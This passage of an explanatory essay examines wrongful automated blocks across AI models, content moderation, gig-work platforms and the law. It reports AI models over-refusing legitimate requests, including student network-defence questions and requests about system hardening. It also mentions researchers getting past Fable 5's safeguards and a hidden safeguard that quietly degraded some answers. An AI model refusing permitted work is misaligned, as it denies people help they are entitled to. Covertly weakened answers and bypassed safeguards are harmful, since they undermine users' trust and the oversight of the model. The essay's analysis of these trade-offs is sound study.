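*Blind Refusal* cites a test of 32 models in which safety scores and over-refusal rates had a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean identical rankings). Models that refused harmful requests more often usually also refused harmless ones more often. This suggests that the models differed mainly in how cautious they were, and less in how well they could tell the two kinds of request apart.

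A better model, like a better sensor, can reduce both errors. For the June system card, Anthropic gave its models 61 malicious programming requests and 61 acceptable ones, ten times each. Sonnet 4.6 refused 76.6% of the malicious requests and helped with 97.3% of the acceptable ones. Mythos 5, without the extra filters, did better on both, at 90.3% and 99.6%. But its predecessor, Mythos Preview, had refused 95.4% of the malicious requests and helped with only 91.1% of the acceptable ones, so the change from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 looks more like a change in the threshold for refusing. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 refuses malicious programming requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more of the acceptable ones.

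Tests written by a developer may not resemble what people ask under pressure. Campbell and colleagues at Scale AI used 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which students defend computer networks against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 291 of them (12.2%), counting evasive or deliberately vague answers as refusals. The rate was 6.6% for the most permissive model and 19.5% for the strictest. It reached 43.8% for requests about system hardening (making a computer more difficult to attack).

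The models refused students who said they had permission more often (21.8%) than those who did not say so (11.6%). Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to treat such statements as a trick, since attackers make them too. These models are now old, and the newer results above are much better. But the difficulty remains, because a model usually cannot check whether the person has permission.

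### Posts, accounts and jobs

Online platforms make far more blocking decisions than they could review by hand. EU law requires them to file a statement of reasons in a public database for each restriction. In *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*, Chiara Drolsbach and Nicolas Pröllochs examined 156 million of these statements from two months of 2023. They found that platforms had detected and decided most cases automatically, although X, formerly Twitter, reported using no automation.

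The database shows what platforms did but not whether they were right. In January 2025, Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, wrote that one or two in every ten removals might have been mistakes, and that Meta was removing less than 1% of the content people posted each day. By those estimates, Meta wrongly removed less than 0.2% of posts. That figure is more useful to someone about to post, while the 10% to 20% error rate among removals is more useful to someone whose post has been removed.

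Meta then required its systems to be more confident before they removed a post. In its report for the first quarter of 2025, it said that mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half. Over the same period, the share of Facebook views that went to violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the rise partly to people sharing more of that content and partly to its effort to make fewer mistakes. One would expect this trade-off, but the company's figures don't separate the two causes.

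### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

According to the European Commission, EU users challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems over roughly two years from 2024, and platforms reversed about 30% of them. Users can also go to independent dispute bodies. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

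Reversal rates of 30% or 52% on appeal don't show how often platforms err, because people who appeal are not a random sample. Suppose a platform removes a million posts and 2% of the removals are wrong. People appeal one in ten of the 20,000 wrong removals and one in 500 of the 980,000 correct ones, which makes 2,000 justified appeals and 1,960 unjustified ones. If the reviewers judge every appeal correctly, they reverse about half of the removals they review, although only 2% of all removals were wrong.

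The reversal rate can also understate the error rate. Suppose instead that 20% of the removals are wrong, but the appeal form is hard to find and only one in 100 of the people wrongly blocked uses it. One in 50 of the people rightly blocked also appeals, hoping to get lucky. Reviewers then reverse 2,000 of the 18,000 appealed decisions, or 11%.

Reversals don't always mean that a reviewer found a mistake. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body, decides for the user by default when a platform fails to supply the disputed content. In its first report, it said it had overturned more than three quarters of about 1,500 decisions, a figure that includes these defaults.

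To estimate the true rate of wrongful blocks, a platform would have to draw a random sample of its blocks, including those nobody appealed, and have independent people judge them. It would also need a sample of what it didn't block, to estimate how much it should have. This should be easier than studying phantom braking, since companies log every block and can usually keep the content that triggered it.

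### Minor nuisances and lost livelihoods

Carmakers have usually tolerated missed emergencies to avoid wrongful stops, while Anthropic has made the opposite choice and tolerated wrongful blocks. Both choices can follow from the same cost rule. A car that stops on a motorway can cause a pile-up, so C is high. A person whose question goes to a slightly weaker model usually loses very little and often still gets a good answer.

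If ten million people each lose a minute to a needless refusal, they lose about 167,000 hours in total, even though none of them is likely to complain. A few people lose much more. Campbell and colleagues note that a security team in the middle of an attack has no time to rephrase its questions. A doctor who relies on a model for help with an unusual poisoning might get a worse answer because the question mentions a toxin.

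Wrongly closing someone's account can do more harm than wrongly refusing to answer a question. Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times in 2022 that a father in San Francisco had photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor. Google flagged the pictures as child abuse and closed his account, so he lost his email, his phone number and years of photographs. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google still refused to restore the account.

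A block can immediately stop a gig worker's income. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a black courier in England, lost access to Uber Eats in 2021 after the app repeatedly asked him for selfies to confirm his identity. Uber later reinstated him and paid him a settlement, though it denied that automated face recognition was the reason he lost access. Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) surveyed 127 platform workers in Texas, 40 of whom had been locked out of an app at some point. Nearly half of those 40 were later cleared of wrongdoing. The sample is small and may over-represent workers with grievances, so it is weak evidence of how often apps suspend people wrongly.

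### When a miss could be catastrophic

Anthropic justifies its biology filter by arguing that a single miss could be disastrous. The company believes Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help they could not find elsewhere. It also says that without a very broad filter, it would have had to delay the whole model by weeks or months for everyone, including the many people who never ask about biology.

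The cost rule supports this if the stakes are high enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that answering a malicious request has a one in 100,000 chance of leading to an attack that does $100 billion of harm. The expected harm from answering it, B, is then $1 million. If a wrongful block costs an honest user $5, the filter should block a type of request when at least about one in 200,000 of the people who make it are malicious. If the block costs a scientist $500 in lost work, that threshold rises to about one in 2,000.

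Unlike carmakers, developers also have to be cautious because people may try to deceive their systems. For example, a person who wants help with a weapon may disguise the request as ordinary research. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company therefore blocks a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Someone who gets slightly past the filter is then likely to reach only harmless material.

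Critics can reply that B is often much smaller than it looks, because a block prevents almost no harm if the person can get the same help elsewhere. Campbell and colleagues argue that attackers can use models without such restrictions, so refusals mainly burden defenders. This argument is strong for routine security work but weaker for abilities that only the most advanced models have, the ones Anthropic says it most wants to protect.

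The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic responded that many users had complained the safeguards were too broad. It could not check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. On 26 June the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic found in tests that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, but it still trained a stricter filter. The filter stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine programming.

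If the company's tests are right, blocking that technique averted almost no harm, and the extra false positives were not justified under the cost rule. They may still have been worth accepting to get the model back online. A developer in this position has good reason to fear a publicised miss more than thousands of unnecessary blocks. But customers give developers a reason to block less. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

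### Blocks that nobody can see

At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard against helping rivals build advanced AI. According to the original system card, quoted in Willison (2026), the safeguard would not be visible to users and would make the model less effective. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a critical review on LessWrong, replied that the low rate understates the problem, because if many more users suspect sabotage whenever an answer about machine learning looks odd, the lost trust can do more harm than the blocks themselves. That seems right. Also, unlike Ms Peyrache, who knew that her car had stopped, a user who doesn't know about a block can't complain about it or decide to try another tool, so the developer never hears about many of its mistakes.

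Within days, Anthropic made the safeguard visible and had it reroute requests to an Opus model, as the other safeguards did. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), adding that users might see more false positives while the company refined its filters.

### Letting known professionals through

Developers can also reduce wrongful blocks by learning more about who is asking. Anthropic now has a verification programme that gives life scientists more permissive filters, and its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the company is starting to consider signals of an account's trustworthiness. Knowing more about the user also helps reduce wrongful blocks by court-ordered alcohol interlocks.

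Suppose one in 10,000 requests about a certain virus is malicious, but only one in a million requests from verified laboratories is. If a wrongful block costs $5, as in the first calculation above, the filter should block requests from the general public and allow those from the laboratories. This approach is less helpful to a student, an independent researcher or a doctor in a small clinic, who may be just as honest but find it harder to prove.

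## What does the law require of AI systems that may block people?

People usually have no legal right to an explanation or a second opinion when a chatbot wrongly refuses to answer their question, because most laws on automated decisions apply only when the consequences are serious. A courier who loses access to a delivery app has much stronger rights, at least in parts of the European Union.

Suppose that on Friday 4 December 2026 a platform's fraud software suspends a courier who normally earns €400 a week. The software wrongly classified his location data as fake because tall buildings had disrupted his phone's GPS signal. The table lists the main laws that he, or someone in a similar position, might rely on.

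| Law | Which blocks it covers | What the person can demand, and from whom | How fast | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Decisions by software alone that significantly affect someone | Human review and an explanation, from the organisation that made the decision | One month, or three for complex requests | Yes, since 2018 |
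| EU AI Act, Article 14 | "High-risk" systems, including many that manage workers | Nothing directly, but developers must make human oversight possible | No deadline | No, mostly from 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on most high-risk systems | An explanation, from the organisation using the system | No deadline | Formally yes, but probably with little effect yet |
| EU Digital Services Act | Removed posts and restricted accounts on online platforms | Reasons and a complaint procedure, from the platform, then an independent dispute body | Reasons at once; the dispute body normally has 90 days | Yes, fully since February 2024 |
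| EU Platform Work Directive | Suspensions and dismissals of people who work through apps | A human decision, written reasons and a review, from the platform | Reasons the same day; a review within two weeks | Only in countries that have adopted it |
| California privacy rules | Significant decisions in which software replaces human judgement | An explanation, and an opt-out or a human appeal, from the business | Usually 45 days for an explanation | No, from 1 January 2027 |
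| Seattle deactivation ordinance | Deactivation of app-based workers | Notice, records and human review, from the platform | Usually 14 days' notice | Yes, since January 2025 |

### Data protection law

Article 22 prohibits organisations from letting software alone make decisions that significantly affect someone. The law firm TLT lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law allows it. Under the first two, the person can still ask for human review. The platform would probably rely on the contract exception, but it would struggle to show that its contracts with couriers require automatic suspensions if an employee could check the same evidence in a few minutes.

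An organisation might try to avoid the prohibition by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a low score. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* notes that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases, even if bank staff took part.

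That ruling concerned a score that one company supplied to another, but its reasoning could also apply to a platform whose staff nearly always accept its own software's decisions. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already found in April 2023 that Uber had not shown that its staff had more than a symbolic role in dismissing several drivers.

The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) concerned an Austrian whom a phone company had turned down because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court ruled that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, which a formula or a full technical description would not do. It might be enough to say how different data would have changed the result. For example, the platform could tell the courier that the software would not have flagged him without a two-kilometre jump in his position at 7.14 pm.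 He could then answer that he was among tower blocks at the time.

Platforms may object that fraudsters could use such explanations to avoid detection. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that a company claiming the details are a trade secret must give them to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. This protects real secrets but makes the courier wait longer for his answer.

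A recent decision on Uber closely resembles his case. The Dutch data protection regulator fined the company €824,990,000 in August 2026, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, its French counterpart. Uber's software had temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud, with no human involved in the decision. Uber is appealing. It told the Associated Press that it had ended these policies years ago and now provides human reviews and appeals (ABC News, *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts*, 2026).

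In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which software may decide alone. The proposal would also make clear that a company may automate a decision even if a human could make it, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The Commission's wider package would weaken workers' data rights, according to a European Trade Union Institute study described in Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026).

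National governments seem less keen on changing the article. Their first compromise text appeared to drop the restructuring, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a digital rights group. The governments agreed on a negotiating position in October 2026 (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), but the courier can rely on the existing text until a new law takes effect.

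### The AI Act's delayed duties

The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI that companies use to monitor workers or end their contracts. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust machines too much, disregard the systems' output and stop them.

These duties were meant to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, mainly because the technical standards were late. Even then, Article 14 may not help the courier, because software already on the market before the new date is exempt unless its design changes significantly. Companies update fraud software often, so courts may have to decide which updates are significant.

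Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision that harms them. The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not postpone this article, so it has formally applied since August. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them do not apply until December 2027. The exemption for older systems also seems to cover the companies that use them. The courier should therefore base his request for an explanation on the GDPR.

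Several of the machines in earlier sections fall largely outside these duties. The Act leaves oversight of AI in cars and aircraft mainly to their own safety rules. Its high-risk category for credit scoring excludes software that detects financial fraud, so a bank customer whose payment is on hold for suspected fraud can't rely on Article 14.

### Platform rules in Europe

The Digital Services Act mainly protects people who post or sell things online. A platform that removes a post or suspends its author must explain why and disclose any use of automation. The user has at least six months to complain for free, and the platform may not let software alone decide the complaint. An independent body can then review the dispute, but its decision does not bind the platform. The smallest companies are exempt from the complaint and dispute procedures. Legislators designed these rules for content,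 so they are poorly suited to a suspension based on a phone's location data.

The Platform Work Directive fits the courier's case best. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) explains that, under the directive, only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss him. The platform must also give him written reasons and a contact person to discuss them with. If the suspension violated his rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of the original decision or, if that is impossible, compensate him. But the platform has two weeks from the day he requests a review to answer him. If he asks five days after the suspension, it can reply on day 19, five days after it should have corrected the mistake.

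EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and only four met the deadline (Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted three countries that had done so: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which Haász (2026) lists with the other three in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*.

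A courier in Milan can therefore probably use these rights already. A courier in Berlin has to rely on the GDPR instead, because a directive does not normally bind private companies until national law puts it into effect, and Germany had not published a draft. If both platforms took all the time the law allows before admitting their mistake, the courier in Milan would lose about €800. The courier in Berlin would lose about €1,700, or €5,200 if the platform called his request complex and took three months.

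### A patchwork in the United States

American federal law gives couriers no general right to reasons or human review when a platform suspends them. If the suspension is based on another company's background report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets the courier dispute the report, and the company that wrote it normally has 30 days to investigate. The Act generally does not cover fraud checks that a platform runs on its own data.

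US law lets the Federal Trade Commission act against unfair business practices, and the agency has used this power over wrongful interventions. In 2023 it alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used face recognition that wrongly matched customers to suspected shoplifters, and that staff had followed some of these customers around the shop or told them to leave. Rite Aid agreed not to use the technology for security for five years. Customers cannot sue under that law themselves, so they depend on the agency to act.

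Some local rules are stronger. Seattle's ordinance requires platforms to give workers 14 days' notice before deactivating them, whereas most European rights begin once a person is blocked. The notice requirement has an exception for egregious misconduct, which may well cover alleged fraud. California's rules will apply only if software replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. A company can avoid them by having a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. PPC Land mentions a proposed federal law, the SECURE Data Act, that would let people opt out of profiling that drives decisions about employment, housing or healthcare.

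### High accuracy and many wrongful blocks

None of these laws sets a maximum rate of wrongful blocks. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and their developers to state the accuracy in the instructions. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation. Companies could comply with both laws without giving the courier enough information to work out how often suspensions are wrong.

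In an invented example, a platform checks 100,000 couriers, of whom 500 are cheating. Its software suspends 400 of the cheats and 1% of the honest couriers, which is 995 people. The software classifies 98.9% of all couriers correctly, but 71% of those it suspends are honest. Software that never suspended anyone would classify 99.5% correctly, so a regulator who looked only at overall accuracy would prefer it.

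A limit on wrongful blocks alone would not be enough, because software that never intervenes would meet it. A useful rule has to cover both wrongful blocks and failures to intervene when needed, as FMVSS 127 does, though crudely, for automatic braking.

### Do human reviewers catch the mistakes?

European law relies heavily on human review to correct such errors. According to PPC Land, the Dutch regulator argued in draft guidance that reviewers must have real authority to overrule the software and must do so when warranted. But this authority does little to correct errors if reviewers tend to assume the software is right.

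In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced group was right 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%. Unlike many reviewers at platforms, these were specialists looking at the evidence themselves.

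Other experiments suggest that the problem isn't specific to machines. In three studies in the Netherlands, reported by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc in 2023, people were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. That is only slightly reassuring, because a reviewer who defers to any confident adviser is still a poor safeguard.

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used software that accused unemployed people of benefit fraud. Robert Charette reported in IEEE Spectrum in 2018 that 85% of the 40,195 accusations made by software alone were wrong, compared with 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had some part. The staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so their judgement may not explain the whole difference. The Michigan Supreme Court later let victims seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. The US constitution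 guarantees due process against governments but not against private platforms.

Weak review can still be worth having. Suppose the platform's reviewers did as badly as the least experienced radiologists. They would reinstate 199 of the 995 honest couriers and mistakenly reinstate 80 of the 400 cheats. At five minutes a case and €30 an hour, the reviews would cost about €3,500. If reinstatement saves each honest courier €800, the reviews do more good than harm as long as reinstating a cheat costs less than about €1,900. But 796 honest couriers would stay suspended, and they might find it harder to use Article 22, since the platform could now argue that a human had made the decision.

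The order in which reviewers see the evidence seems to matter. In experiments that Ujué Agudo and colleagues published in 2024, people judging a defendant's guilt were less influenced by wrong advice from an AI system if they gave their own judgement first. A platform could similarly show reviewers a courier's location data before revealing the software's conclusion. To work well, this would have to include some couriers whom the software had cleared, because reviewers who saw only flagged cases would already know its conclusion.

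### Rights that begin after the harm

Even a good review often comes too late. More than 170 Uber drivers complained through a French human rights group in 2020, and the Dutch regulator fined the company six years later. The fine does not compensate the drivers, who would have to claim damages separately. Uber also may not end up paying it. According to an analysis cited by PPC Land, nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under legal challenge.

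Many people never use their rights. In the Dutch regulator's survey, nearly two in five residents did not know they could ask for human intervention. The EU's new Product Liability Directive won't make up for this, because it does not cover earnings lost solely through a suspension.

The Platform Work Directive tries to prevent harm from wrongful suspensions by requiring a human to make the decision before a worker is suspended. The drawback is that real cheats can keep working until someone reviews their case. If they gain a few euros per delivery, the platform loses little by waiting several hours for a reviewer. The delay would be much harder to defend if a passenger had accused a driver of assault, so a platform that carries passengers needs reviewers on duty at night.

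### Proposals for better accountability

One of several proposals to strengthen these rules came in 2019, when Margaret Mitchell and colleagues suggested that developers publish a "model card" with each AI model. The card would give the model's false positive and false negative rates separately, including for different groups of people. A card for the fraud software would show that it flags 1% of honest couriers. The main objection is that developers usually choose the tests and assess the results themselves. For example, a platform that counts every unchallenged suspension as correct will report very few mistakes.

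Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka (2017) proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", modelled on aircraft flight recorders, to store what their sensors detect and what they decide. If the fraud software kept a similar record, the courier could show that his position had jumped in a way no bicycle could. But a complete record would also threaten his privacy, because the platform could use it to monitor his movements. Deleting records quickly would reduce that risk but might destroy the evidence before he complained.

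For incidents that affect more than one person, Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of Georgetown University proposed a mixed reporting system in 2024. Companies would have to report certain AI incidents, and both companies and the public could choose to report others. Investigators could then notice if suspensions clustered around tower blocks in several cities. These reports would not give an error rate, just as complaints about phantom braking don't, and someone would have to read them. PPC Land reports that European data protection authorities are already struggling with a growing number of complaints, partly because of AI.

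In 2021 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but objected to its being indefinite, and gave the company six months to choose a proportionate penalty. It also recommended that Facebook suspend influential accounts for a fixed period and assess the risk before the period ends. People made the decision to suspend Trump, but a time limit could apply equally well to a block by software. The objection to time limits is that automatic expiry frees cheats along with honest people. If the platform can renew blocks instead, overworked reviewers may renew all of them.

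Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed in 2019 that makers of highly automated vehicles pay for injuries arising from their use, without anyone having to prove a defect. Critics can object that manufacturers would pay for some crashes that no better design could have prevented. The proposal covers only physical injuries, but a platform could similarly pay couriers a fixed sum for each day of wrongful suspension, whether or not it had been careless. As with the banks, this would give the platform a reason to raise its threshold for suspending people. Somebody would still have to decide which suspensions were wrongful, and if the platform decided, it would have to pay each honest courier it cleared.
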